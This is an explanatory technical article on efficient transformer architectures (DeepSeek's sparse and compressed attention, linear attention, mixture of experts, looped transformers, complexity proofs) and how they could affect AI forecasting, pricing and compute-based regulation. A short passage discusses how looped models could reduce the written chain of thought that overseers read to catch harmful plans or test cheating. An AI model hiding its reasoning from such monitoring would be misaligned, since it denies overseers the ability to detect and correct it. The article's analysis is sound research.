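# Efficient transformer architectures and the safety-relevant capability trends of large AI models

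## What attention costs, and which trends efficient designs could change

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It chooses each token based on its context, which includes the user's prompt, any documents or tool outputs, and the text it has already written. Nearly all large language models are transformers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) proposed the transformer for machine translation, where the inputs were mostly single sentences. Some current models accept a million tokens, roughly the length of several long novels. At that length, attention would account for most of the computation in a standard transformer, and developers have worked hard on substitutes that need less.

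Substitutes for attention matter to people outside engineering. Forecasters extrapolate from past relationships between computing power, price and ability. Regulators use training compute as a rough indicator of a model's potential danger, and safety researchers read the reasoning that models write out. A change of architecture could disrupt some of these practices but not others, depending on which computing demands it reduces.

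### Inside a transformer layer

A transformer represents each token as a vector of d numbers, where d is the model's width, and passes these vectors through a stack of L layers. In each layer, attention first moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each token's vector separately, using the same weights at every position. The 2017 model had a width of 512 and two stacks of six layers, one to read the source sentence and one to write the translation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has 61 layers and a width of 7,168.

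An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. For the current token, the layer takes the dot product of its query with its own key and the key of each earlier token. It divides each product by the square root of the number of dimensions in the key, to keep the scores in a workable range, and converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values. For example, a model might be drafting a clause on page 200 of a contract and have just written "Supplier". If the keys from the definition on page 2 score highly against the current query, the content of that definition passes directly into the current token's vector, regardless of distance. In practice, each layer runs several of these operations, called heads, in parallel on narrower vectors, with about the same total computation.

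Full attention, the standard form, scores each token against itself and every earlier token. The tenth token needs ten scores and the millionth needs a million, so a text of n tokens needs n(n+1)/2 scores in each head of each layer. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the work, which is why engineers call attention quadratic. Vaswani and colleagues estimated the computation in an attention layer to be on the order of n²d, where d is the length of the vector representing each token. They noted that this compared well with older designs as long as n was below d, and suggested restricting attention to nearby tokens for very long sequences.

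When a model generates text, the keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the software stores them in the KV cache. Without it, the model would reprocess the whole text for every new token. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model engineering, gives the cache's size as 2·B·L·T·H_KV·d_h·b bytes, where the 2 accounts for keys and values, B is the number of texts in progress, L is the number of layers, T is the number of tokens retained, H_KV is the number of key-value heads, d_h is the count of numbers per head, and b is the number of bytes per number.

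### Training compute, compute per token, and memory

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. The backward pass, which computes the corrections to the weights, takes about twice as many operations. Together they give the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per training token, which ignores the scores and weighted sums of attention. For a fixed dataset, the compute for those grows in proportion to context length, not its square, because a longer context divides the same tokens into fewer, longer pieces. *Ring Attention with Blockwise Transformers for Near-Infinite Context* (2023) estimates that, for a model of 170 billion parameters, making the context 3,072 times longer than 4,096 tokens multiplies training compute by about 163.

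Users pay for the compute used to generate each token. This compute has a constant part, about 2 FLOP per parameter, and an attention part that grows with the number of tokens already in the context.

Memory is often a tighter limit than compute. Many users can share one copy of the weights, but every conversation needs its own KV cache, so long contexts reduce the number of conversations a chip can serve at once. The cache also limits speed. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, shows that attention during generation is limited by how fast the hardware can read the cache, never by arithmetic. A design that halves the FLOP of attention but doesn't change the cache may therefore save much less than half the time.

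### A worked example

Attention's share of the compute depends on the length of the text relative to the width of the model. The count below follows *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) and applies to a standard dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token.

1. Attention has four weight matrices of size d × d (for queries, keys, values and output), which makes 4d² parameters. The feed-forward network has two matrices, one from width d to 4d and one back, which makes 8d². A layer therefore has 12d² parameters and the model N = 12Ld².
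2. Passing one token through these weights costs 2N = 24Ld² FLOP.
3. For a token with m tokens before it, the dot products with the keys cost 2md FLOP per layer and the weighted sum of the values another 2md. Over a sequence of n tokens m averages n/2, so attention costs 2nd per layer on average, or 2Lnd in the whole model.
4. The ratio of attention to everything else is 2Lnd / 24Ld² = n/(12d).

The number of layers cancels out of the ratio. Training triples both quantities, so the ratio stays the same. The derivation in *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-generation model, gives 6Lnd for attention in training, three times the figure in step 3.

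The table applies the formula to a hypothetical dense model with the width and depth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro but with full attention. Such a model would have about 38 billion parameters. The last token of a sequence attends to n tokens instead of the average n/2, so its ratio is double the average.

| Context (tokens) | Attention relative to the rest, average | Attention relative to the rest, last token | KV cache at one byte per number |
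|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 5% | 10% | 3.6 GB |
| 16,384 | 19% | 38% | 14 GB |
| 65,536 | 76% | 1.5 times | 57 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 12 times | 23 times | 870 GB |

At a million tokens, the cache for one conversation would take more than twenty times the memory of the weights, which need 38 GB at the same precision. Real models usually share keys and values between heads, so their caches are smaller. The compute ratios also depend on the assumptions. How To Scale Your Model gives n/(8d), because it counts later tokens as well as earlier ones and assumes a larger feed-forward network. By that count, attention starts to take more compute than the rest of the model at about 57,000 tokens, and by Kaplan's at about 86,000. Both crossovers are far above 4,096 tokens and far below a million.

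So even if attention required no compute, training on sequences of 4,096 tokens would take less than 5% less compute. Kaplan and colleagues, who mostly worked with 1,024-token sequences, left the attention term out of their training estimates. At a million tokens, the same improvement would save 92%. DeepSeek's training schedule fits this pattern. V4-Pro began with dense attention on sequences of 4,096 tokens, and the company introduced sparse attention when it lengthened them to 64,000. But more efficient attention can also make it practical to do most of pretraining on long sequences. For the smaller V4-Flash, the dense stage covered the first trillion of 32 trillion tokens, which implies that most of its training ran on sequences of 64,000 tokens or more.

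The larger savings come when models are in use, with long documents, long reasoning and agents. An agent is a model that works through a task by issuing commands and reading the results. As Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains, every result is added to the context, and every later token requires attention computation over all of it. Reasoning also needs long contexts. V4's most thorough reasoning mode calls for a context window of at least 384,000 tokens, a length at which full attention in the model above would take about four and a half times as much compute as the rest of the model. According to DeepSeek, at a context of a million tokens V4-Pro uses 27% of the compute per token and 10% of the KV cache of its predecessor V3.2, which already used sparse attention.

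Commercial models also show signs of the quadratic term. The research group Epoch AI timed how long several of them took to begin answering prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. On its fitted curves, another 10,000 tokens added 0.07 seconds for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra at a context of 100,000 tokens and 0.22 seconds at a million. The fit for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was a straight line, with another 10,000 tokens adding about 0.13 seconds at any length. Epoch AI concludes that full attention plays a much smaller part in the Claude models. Timing is indirect evidence for that, since it includes queues and network delays, and the measurements for Claude Opus 5 were too noisy to determine the shape of its curve.

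### Five families of efficient design

Sparse attention uses only some of the earlier tokens for each new one, often selecting them with an indexer, a small component that scores the candidates using little computation. Compressed attention merges the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into fewer entries, which reduces both the cache size and the amount of arithmetic. Linear attention summarises all earlier tokens in a fixed-size state, so total computation grows in proportion to sequence length. Developers usually combine it with some layers of full or sparse attention in a hybrid model. Mixture of experts keeps attention unchanged but splits the feed-forward network into many sub-networks, and a router activates a few of them for each token. Looped transformers run some of their layers several times before emitting a token, which increases computation without adding stored parameters.

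One model can combine several of these designs. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses sparse attention, compressed attention and a mixture of experts, and activates 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5, two other open model families, have three linear-attention layers for every layer of full attention.

### The trends at stake

Forecasts of AI progress rely heavily on the relation between training compute and capability. Kaplan and colleagues found that a model's loss, its prediction error on new text, falls as a power law in compute, L = (C₀/C)^0.05, where C₀ is a fitted constant. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. If such relations hold, a laboratory or a government can estimate roughly what a planned training run will yield. A more efficient architecture would reach the same abilities with less compute, giving forecasters less warning. Researchers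 measure such an improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute the old method needs to match the new one. Kaplan and colleagues also found that the network's proportions hardly mattered, since a 40-fold change in the ratio of width to depth had only a slight effect. This suggests that redesign would bring modest gains, but the evidence is weak because the comparison varied the shape of standard transformers and kept their attention mechanism.

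The price of a capability determines who can use it and how many copies they can run. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed score on five benchmarks has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, describe a much steeper drop in the cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science, from 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 to 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later. Safeguards that rely on dangerous capabilities being expensive would not last long at either rate.

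A third trend is the growing length of tasks that models can complete, which affects how much they could do without supervision. The evaluation group METR measures the 50% time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that an AI agent completes successfully half the time. According to *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), that horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. The horizon measures task difficulty, and an agent often finishes a task much faster than a human expert would, so a longer context does not directly produce a longer horizon. But hard tasks tend to produce long records of commands and errors, and more efficient attention lets an agent keep more of that record in context and use more tokens to work with it.

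Regulators need a measure they can check before a model's release, and many have chosen training compute. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Efficient designs could make this measure less reliable. A model might reach worrying abilities while staying below the threshold, or it might gain them after training through long reasoning, which efficient attention has made practical and which training compute does not include.

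The last item is more a dependence on written reasoning than a trend. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can carry out only a limited number of successive steps before it produces a token. For longer calculations, it writes intermediate results into its context and builds on them. This chain of thought gives overseers a chance to notice a harmful plan or cheating on a test. Looped transformers could reduce the need for it, since they fit more steps between tokens. More efficient attention may well have the opposite effect, by reducing the compute needed to write at length.

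### Level, slope and yardstick

A new design can shift a trend's level, change its slope, or make the measure used to track it misleading. In Kaplan's formula, a design with a compute-equivalent gain of 2 at every scale has the same effect as doubling C, which shifts the curve but leaves the exponent at 0.05. If the gain instead grew with scale, the exponent would change, and every extrapolation based on the old exponent would become less accurate over time. A comparison at one model size cannot distinguish the two cases.

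The same applies to trends over time. When prices fall 13-fold a year, a single fourfold saving is worth about six and a half months of progress, after which the old rate resumes. The saving may not even show up as a jump, because the historical trend already includes many such savings and would have needed new ones to continue. A change of slope, by contrast, alters the rate itself. For example, Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year on its index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning.

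A trend can continue after the usual way of measuring it becomes unreliable. The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token was accurate for the short sequences of 2020. If the dense model in the table were trained entirely on million-token sequences, the rule would understate its compute by a factor of more than 12, though it could still be close for a model with very sparse attention. Measures of ability also have limits. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a design raised models' time horizons past 16 hours, the published figures would be a poor guide to how high they were.

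## How the main efficient designs work

### Fixed patterns

The simplest way to reduce the compute and memory attention needs is to decide in advance which earlier tokens each layer may use. In sliding-window attention, each token attends only to itself and the W − 1 tokens before it. A text of n tokens then needs about nW scores per head instead of n(n+1)/2. The layer can also discard keys and values once they leave the window, so its cache stops growing. *LatentIndex* (2026) cites earlier work on fixed patterns from 2019 and on combinations of local and global attention from 2020.

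Information from outside the window can still reach a token through successive layers. Each token's vector carries information from its window in the layer below, so each layer extends the reach by about one window, and L layers with a window of W tokens reach back at most about LW tokens. For example, V4-Pro keeps a window of 128 tokens in each of its 61 layers. To rebuild those windows after the software reloads a stored prompt, one option *DeepSeek-V4* gives is to recompute only the last 128 × 61 = 7,808 tokens. Information that travels through the layers this way is averaged several times, so the exact wording of a distant definition is unlikely to survive.

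Developers therefore place some full-attention layers among the window layers. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites recent models from OpenAI and MiMo as examples. If the two kinds of layer alternate, attention compute and the KV cache both fall to about half for long sequences. With five window layers for each full one, they fall to about a sixth. The full layers still compare every pair of tokens, so total attention compute still grows quadratically with sequence length.

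Many designs also keep the first few tokens of the text permanently available. The weights in an attention head must sum to one, and a head that finds nothing relevant tends to put its weight on the first token, whatever that token is. Engineers call this an attention sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a comparison in which the first token received 46.7% of the attention in a standard model. DeepSeek-V4 has a different remedy. It adds a learned constant z′ for each head to the denominator of the attention weights:

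weight of entry j = exp(z_j) / (Σ exp(z_i) + exp(z′))

where z_j is the score of entry j and the sum runs over all the entries that the head reads. The weights can now sum to less than one, and a head can contribute almost nothing.

### Learned selection

Learned selection chooses tokens by their content, so unlike a window, it can select a definition on page 2 of a contract because the model has just written the defined word. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a model that combines the two approaches. Each new token attends to 2,048 tokens: the first 16, the latest 1,024, and 1,008 that an indexer selects.

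*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes the best-known version, DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA). For each new token t, every layer does the following.

1. The indexer computes several short query vectors q(t,j), one for each indexer head j, and a weight w(t,j) for each head. It has already stored one short key k(s) for every earlier token s.
2. It gives each earlier token a score, I(t,s) = Σ_j w(t,j) · ReLU(q(t,j) · k(s)). The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.
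3. The layer keeps the k tokens with the highest scores. In V3.2, k is 2,048.
4. The layer applies ordinary attention to those tokens, with its own larger queries and keys. The index scores only determine which tokens take part, not how much weight they get.

For a text of n tokens, step 4 needs on the order of nk scores instead of n². At a context of 128,000 tokens, attention reads about one token in 64. The indexer still processes every token, but it uses few heads, 8-bit arithmetic and no exponentials.

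The indexer needs its own training procedure. A small change in one score usually doesn't change the set of selected tokens, so the model's errors in predicting text provide no usable signal for improving the scores. DeepSeek instead trained the indexer to imitate full attention. It started from a finished model, V3.1-Terminus, and froze everything except the new indexer. For each token, it summed the attention weights over all heads and rescaled them into a probability distribution, which the indexer learned to match. This stage used 2.1 billion tokens. In a second stage of 944 billion tokens, DeepSeek turned selection on and trained the whole model, with the indexer still learning only by imitation.

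This recipe lets a developer convert an existing model instead of pretraining a new one. However, in the second stage, DeepSeek compares the indexer with the main attention only over the tokens the indexer selected. If the indexer leaves out a relevant token, the comparison doesn't directly correct the omission.

MiniMax Sparse Attention (MSA), from the Chinese company MiniMax, is simpler. It divides the context into blocks of 128 tokens and selects whole blocks. The indexer scores each token with a single dot product, and a block's score is that of its highest-scoring token, so one highly relevant token is enough to get its block selected. The layer reads the 16 best blocks, always including the current one, which is again at most 2,048 tokens. MSA selects blocks separately for each group of heads that share keys and values, whereas DSA makes one selection for all heads.

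Blocks suit the hardware because a chip reads neighbouring data much faster than scattered data. But selecting blocks is less precise, since 16 blocks cover at most 16 separate stretches of text, while DSA can pick 2,048 isolated tokens. Lai and colleagues built MSA into a model with 109 billion parameters, which performed about as well as a version with full attention. At a million tokens, MSA cut attention compute per token by a factor of 28.4. The model read the prompt 14.2 times faster and generated text 7.6 times faster.

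Neither design makes the KV cache smaller. Any later token might select any earlier one, so the software has to keep all the keys and values, plus the indexer's keys. In return, a token that attention ignores for one query is still available, intact, for the next.

### Compression in DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek-V4 does reduce the cache, by merging neighbouring tokens into shared entries. It uses two kinds of layer. Compressed Sparse Attention (CSA) merges a few tokens at a time and then selects among the results:

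1. For each token j, the layer computes an entry c_j of 512 numbers and a set of merging weights s_j.
2. After every m = 4 tokens, it stores one compressed entry, C = Σ_j s_j ⊙ c_j, where ⊙ means multiplication number by number. The sum covers eight tokens, the latest four and the four before them, so neighbouring entries overlap. For each of the 512 positions, the eight weights sum to one.
3. The layer merges the indexer's keys in the same way and scores the compressed keys with the DSA formula.
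4. Attention reads the k best entries, where k is 1,024 in V4-Pro and 512 in the smaller V4-Flash. Each entry serves as both key and value, which halves the storage again.

Heavily Compressed Attention (HCA) merges every m′ = 128 tokens into one entry, without overlap. So few entries remain that the layer attends to all of them and needs no indexer.

Both kinds of layer also keep the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, partly because recent tokens tend to matter most. This is also necessary because a token cannot use the merged entry for its own group without using information from later tokens.

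V4-Pro has 30 CSA layers and 31 HCA layers. The first two layers are HCA, and the rest alternate between CSA and HCA. The table shows how many entries the model handles to produce one new token with a context of a million tokens. The last column includes the 128-token window.

| | Layers | Entries the indexer scores | Entries attention reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One CSA layer | | 250,000 | 1,152 |
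| One HCA layer | | none | 7,940 |
| One full-attention layer | | none | 1,000,000 |
| V4-Pro | 61 | 7.5 million | 281,000 |
| Same depth, full attention | 61 | none | 61 million |

V4-Pro's attention therefore reads about one entry for every 217 that full attention would, but its indexers score about 27 times as many entries as its attention reads.

Scoring an entry with the indexer takes much less compute than attending to it. The indexer has 64 heads of 128 numbers, so scoring one entry takes about 16,000 FLOP. The main attention has 128 heads of 512 numbers and uses each entry twice, which takes about 262,000 FLOP. We can use these figures to roughly reconstruct DeepSeek's headline result that V4-Pro needs 27% of the compute per token of V3.2 at this length. The estimate below assumes that V3.2, which has 61 layers and 37 billion active parameters, used the same compute per entry.

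| Billion FLOP per token at a million tokens | V3.2 | V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 74 | 98 |
| Indexer | 999 | 123 |
| Attention | 33 | 74 |
| Total | 1,106 | 295 |

The ratio of the totals is 27%, in line with the reported figure. On this estimate, the whole saving comes from the indexer. V4-Pro uses more compute than V3.2 for its weights and for attention itself, but it scores an eighth as many entries, because only half the layers have an indexer and each indexer scores one entry per four tokens. V4-Flash, a smaller model, needs 10% of V3.2's compute per token and 7% of its cache.

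A breakdown by the developers of vLLM, open-source software for running language models, also makes DeepSeek's tenfold cache reduction plausible. They estimate that with 16-bit numbers, the cache for one conversation of about a million tokens takes up 9.62 GiB in V4-Pro and 83.9 GiB in a V3.2-style model. The CSA layers account for about 97% of the 9.62 GiB, and lower-precision storage roughly halves the total. V4-Pro's cache is about 2% of the size it would be with a common form of full attention that uses eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each.

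Raschka advises reading the efficiency figures as results for the whole model, since V4 also changed its numerical precision, training data and other components. He also points out that the design loses some token-level detail in older text in exchange for its efficiency. This loss differs in kind from the one in DSA because the layer fixes its merging weights when it processes the text, before any later question arrives. If a digit in an account number gets little weight at that point, no later query can restore it from the merged entry.

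### Why selection is still quadratic

DSA, MSA and CSA all limit how many entries attention reads, but the search for those entries still covers the entire context. An entry's relevance depends on the new token's query, so the indexer can't reuse the scores it computed for the previous token. Over a text of n tokens, DSA's indexer makes n(n+1)/2 comparisons, as many as full attention, but each one takes less compute.

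The compute formulas for MSA show where this leads. Lai and colleagues give the attention FLOP for a whole text as

full attention: 2 · H · d · n²

MSA: G · d_idx · n² + 4 · H · d · n · 2,048

where H is the number of query heads, d their size, G the number of groups and d_idx the size of the indexer's vectors. The last term grows in proportion to n, but the indexer's term contains n². As n grows, the saving approaches a ceiling of 2Hd / (G·d_idx). The reported factor of 28.4 at a million tokens implies that this ceiling is 32. At that length the indexer already accounts for about 89% of the attention compute that remains, so a context of ten or a hundred million tokens would hardly improve the ratio.

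Measurements of running time are consistent with this. *AttentionIndex* (2026) found that, for a million-token prompt, scoring and selection took 53% of the processing time in V4-Flash and 58% in GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. In GLM-5.3, they took 5.2 times as long as the sparse attention itself. In *Latent Sparse Attention*, Kubicek, Caciolai and colleagues (2026) timed one attention layer of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash while it processed the last part of a ten-million-token prompt. Indexing took 98% of the time. If it had taken no time, the layer would have run 58 times faster.

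Most remedies divide the computation by a fixed number. CSA does so by merging four keys into one. *IndexCache* (2026) puts the indexing computation for a model with N layers and a text of length L at the order of NL². It reduces this by letting several layers share the same selection of tokens, which works because neighbouring layers tend to choose similar ones. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 do this too. With all these methods, the work per token still doubles when the context doubles.

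A newer approach is to organise the keys in advance, somewhat as a library arranges books by subject so that a reader need not check every shelf. Zhang, Xiao and Zhang (2026), in *LongCat Recall Sparse Attention*, take each completed stretch of 1,024 tokens and split its index keys repeatedly in half, according to which of two very different keys they point towards. After seven rounds there are 128 groups of eight similar keys. The software stores the average of each group, its centre, and packs eight groups into a page. A search then has two stages:

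- The new token's query is compared with every group centre, and each page gets the score of its best group.
- The indexer scores the individual keys on the best pages, along with the first 64 tokens, the latest 512 and any that the software has not yet grouped. The top scorers go to attention.

At 1,048,576 tokens, the first stage compares the query with 131,072 centres instead of all the keys. Selection ran 4.7 times faster than in DSA. The method still scores one centre for every eight keys, so it too is quadratic, but with a smaller constant.

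Latent Sparse Attention, a method from Kubicek and colleagues, first projects the keys into a smaller space. There it groups similar keys into buckets, and the buckets into successively larger clusters, forming a tree. Starting at the top of the tree, it compares each query with a few cluster centres, keeps the best matches and searches only inside those clusters. The number of comparisons per token grows with the logarithm of the context length, so doubling the context adds a few comparisons per token rather than doubling them. A text of n tokens needs on the order of n log n comparisons in total.

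At ten million tokens, replacing the original sparse attention in a GLM-5.3-Flash layer with Latent Sparse Attention made the layer 22.7 times faster at processing a prompt and 4.6 times faster at generating text. Kubicek and colleagues converted the model by training only small projection matrices in each layer. Their main results are for a flat version, which scores every bucket, so its compute still grows quadratically with context length. They report a similar trend for the tree version.

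Grouping keys creates a new way to miss a relevant token. The key for the definition of "Supplier" may match the query perfectly but belong to a group whose average does not. Small groups of similar keys reduce that risk, as does scoring a page by its best group. A tree has more levels at which a wrong choice can exclude the right key.

### Linear attention and hybrids

Linear attention avoids the search altogether, because it keeps no list of earlier tokens. Each head has a state S, a matrix of fixed size, which it updates once per token. In the basic version,

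S_t = S_(t−1) + v_t k_tᵀ

o_t = S_t q_t

where q_t, k_t and v_t are the token's query, key and value, and o_t is the output. The product v_t k_tᵀ is a matrix that associates the key with the value. Substituting the first line into the second repeatedly gives o_t = Σ_i v_i (k_i · q_t), a sum of all values so far, each multiplied by the match between its key and the query. This is full attention without the exponential and the rescaling of the weights. Leaving those out is what allows the layer to add everything up in advance.

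If each key and each value has 128 numbers, the state has 16,384 numbers, as many as a full-attention head's cache holds after 64 tokens.

A matrix of that size can't hold a million associations separately. If all keys have length one and the model looks up the value of token i with a query equal to k_i, the result is v_i plus an unwanted v_j (k_j · k_i) for every other token j. Each extra term vanishes only if k_j is at right angles to k_i, and a space of 128 dimensions has room for only 128 keys at right angles to one another. *Gated Delta Networks* (Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh, 2024) describes collisions between memories as inevitable once a text has more tokens than the space has dimensions.

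Their design, Gated DeltaNet, manages the limited space better. Say a contract sets a price of 40 and a later amendment changes it to 55, and both sentences produce the same key. The basic rule would add the values, and a lookup would return 95. The delta rule first looks up what the state holds for the key and then writes only a correction:

S_t = S_(t−1) + β_t (v_t − S_(t−1) k_t) k_tᵀ

The number β_t, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. With β_t = 1 the lookup returns 55, and with β_t = 0.5 it returns 47.5. On its own, though, this rule edits one association at a time and cannot quickly clear out a topic that is over. Gated DeltaNet therefore multiplies the old state by a decay factor α_t, also between 0 and 1, before each correction:

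S_t = α_t S_(t−1) + β_t (v_t − α_t S_(t−1) k_t) k_tᵀ

The model computes α_t and β_t from the current token, so it learns when to forget and when to overwrite.

Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), from the Chinese company Moonshot, replaces the single decay factor with a separate one for each dimension of the key. In the formula, which *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) sets out next to the one for Gated DeltaNet, a diagonal matrix D_t takes the place of α_t:

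S_t = S_(t−1) D_t + β_t (v_t − S_(t−1) D_t k_t) k_tᵀ

A head can then forget some features quickly and keep others for a long time. Another model, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), uses KDA instead of Gated DeltaNet for this more selective forgetting, a choice its developers made after small-scale tests.

Applying these rules one token at a time would make training slow, so the software splits the text into chunks, processes all the tokens within a chunk in parallel with matrix multiplications, and passes only the state from one chunk to the next.

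Better updates do not remove the limit on capacity. In one test by Yang and colleagues, a Gated DeltaNet with 1.3 billion parameters had to find a long random identifier in filler text. It succeeded 86.6% of the time at 1,000 tokens and 27.6% at 4,000. Developers therefore keep some full-attention layers, which can look up any token exactly. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) combined KDA with full attention and reduced the KV cache by up to 75%, as expected if three in four layers have no growing cache. Text generation at a million tokens was up to six times faster. *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention* (2025) recommends three to six linear layers for each full-attention layer, although it tested only models of up to 1.3 billion parameters with a context of 4,096 tokens.

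A hybrid model with full-attention layers still needs compute that grows quadratically with text length. *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) explains that some developers replace those layers with sliding-window attention. Memory use then stays constant at any text length, but no layer has exact access to text that has left the window.

### Mixture of experts

Mixture of experts changes the other half of the layer, the feed-forward network. For a token with vector x, the router computes a score for each sub-network, or expert, and keeps the highest few. The layer's output is

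y = E_shared(x) + Σ_i g_i E_i(x)

where the sum runs over the selected experts, E_i(x) is the output of expert i, and g_i is a weight that the layer derives from the router's score. The shared expert processes every token.

In V4-Pro, each layer has one shared expert and 384 others, of which the router activates six for each token. Each expert consists of three matrices of 7,168 × 3,072 numbers, or 66 million parameters. Across all 61 layers, the experts hold about 1.55 trillion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters, but each token uses only 28 billion of those. Attention and the other components bring the active parameters to 49 billion. At 2 FLOP per active parameter, processing a token takes about 1/33 as much compute as it would in a dense model with the same total number of parameters.

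Using only some of the experts for each token reduces arithmetic but not storage. Different tokens use different experts, so the hardware has to hold all 1.6 trillion parameters and move tokens between chips to reach the right experts.

If the router favoured a few experts, the rest would learn little and the overloaded ones would cause delays. During training, DeepSeek evens out the load with adjustable biases. In the first three layers, a fixed formula replaces the learned router and assigns experts based on the token's identity.

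Routing is also a discrete choice, so small numerical differences can change which experts are selected. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, differences between the training and text-generation software could send the same input to different experts, which destabilised reinforcement learning. DeepSeek now records the experts selected during generation and uses the same ones in training.

### Looped transformers

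Raschka explains looped transformers using Nanbeige4.2-3B as an example, a small open model with 22 layers. A token's vector passes through all 22 layers twice, so the model performs 44 layer steps with the weights of 22 layers.

Compared with a conventional model of 44 layers, this halves the memory for layer weights. It saves hardly any compute, because each step involves the same arithmetic. It also doesn't shrink the cache, because each layer receives different inputs on the second pass and produces different keys and values, which the software must store separately. When Nanbeige's developers tried sharing one cache between the passes, the model got worse.

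The number of passes can be much higher, and it can vary between tokens. Ouro, from ByteDance, runs 48 layers four times, for 192 steps. The Universal Transformer (2018) repeated a single layer, computed a stopping probability for each token after each pass, and stopped processing a token once its probabilities added up to a threshold. In Mixture-of-Recursions (2025), a router like the one in a mixture of experts sets the number of passes for each token.

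A 2025 model with 3.5 billion parameters has two opening layers, a block of four layers that it repeats, and two closing layers. Its developers varied the number of repeats at random during training so that users could choose the number when running the model. With 32 passes through the block, each token goes through 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layer computations, using the weights of only eight layers. The model can also stop early when another pass barely changes its prediction for the next token.

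Looping gives a model more successive steps of computation but doesn't let it store more facts. Raschka cites an experiment in which extra passes improved the model's performance on multi-step mathematics but barely changed how much information it memorised.

### Savings and losses compared

| Design | What it saves | What still grows with context | What it can no longer reach exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
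| Sliding windows with some full layers | Compute and cache in the window layers | Compute per token and cache in the full layers | In window layers, everything before the window |
| Learned selection (DSA, MSA) | Attention compute, and reading of the cache | Indexer work per token; the whole cache | Tokens outside the current selection, though a later token can still select them |
| Compressed Sparse Attention | The same, plus about three quarters of the cache and indexer work | Indexer work and cache, at a quarter of the rate | Single tokens older than the latest 128; entries outside the selection |
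| Heavily Compressed Attention | Over 99% of attention compute and cache at long lengths | Attention and cache, at 1/128 of the rate | Single tokens older than the latest 128, in groups of 128 |
| Linear attention | All growth in compute per token and in memory | Nothing, unless the model keeps full-attention layers | Any earlier token whose key overlaps with others |
| Mixture of experts | Feed-forward compute per token | Attention and cache, as before | No part of the context; each token misses the experts that the router passes over |
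| Looped transformer | Memory for weights | Attention and cache, multiplied by the number of passes through the looped layers | Nothing |

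## What mathematical proofs say about the losses

Every efficient design in the previous section loses something, and better training or a better indexer might recover part of it. Mathematical proofs can identify losses that no engineering will remove. Some proofs about attention are conditional on assumptions that certain older problems have no fast algorithm, and in October 2026 the most widely used of these assumptions turned out to be false. Other proofs rely only on counting bits and need no such assumptions.

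### Finding the most similar pair

Suppose a user gives a language model n documents and asks which two are most alike, perhaps to detect plagiarism. The obvious method compares every pair, which takes about n² steps. Alman and Yu (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations on Subquadratic Alternatives to Transformers*, argue that no architecture can do this in truly subquadratic time, meaning on the order of n^(2−ε) steps for some fixed ε above zero. This limit would rule out a method that takes n^1.9 steps, but not one that takes n²/100.

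Alman and Yu represent each document as a vector of zeros and ones that records which key words it contains. They measure similarity by the cosine, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. The proof is simplest for the opposite task, finding the two documents with the least in common. The proof links three problems.

1. **Satisfiability (SAT).** A formula has N true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each of which needs at least one of its conditions to hold. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of the variables satisfies every clause. Trying all assignments takes about 2^N steps.
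2. **Orthogonal Vectors.** Split the variables into two halves and list all n = 2^(N/2) assignments of each half. Turn each one into a vector with an entry per clause: 0 if this half already satisfies the clause, 1 if it does not. A vector from one list and a vector from the other have a dot product of zero exactly when the two halves together satisfy every clause.
3. **Least similar documents.** Treat each vector as a document's key words, after a small change that merges the two lists. The lowest cosine is zero exactly when an orthogonal pair exists.

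Zhou (2026), in *Quadratic-Time Barriers from Self-Referential SAT*, illustrates the second step with the formula (x₁ or y₁) and (not x₁ or y₂) and (x₂ or not y₁). Setting x₁ false and x₂ true leaves only the first clause open, which gives the vector (1, 0, 0). Setting y₁ true and y₂ false gives (0, 1, 1). The dot product is zero, and the combined assignment satisfies the formula.

A method that found the least similar pair of documents in n^1.9 steps would therefore solve SAT in about 2^(0.95N) steps. This would contradict the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), under which, for every ε above zero, there is a clause length at which SAT cannot be solved in 2^((1−ε)N) steps. The proof for the most similar pair is longer but leads to the same conclusion.

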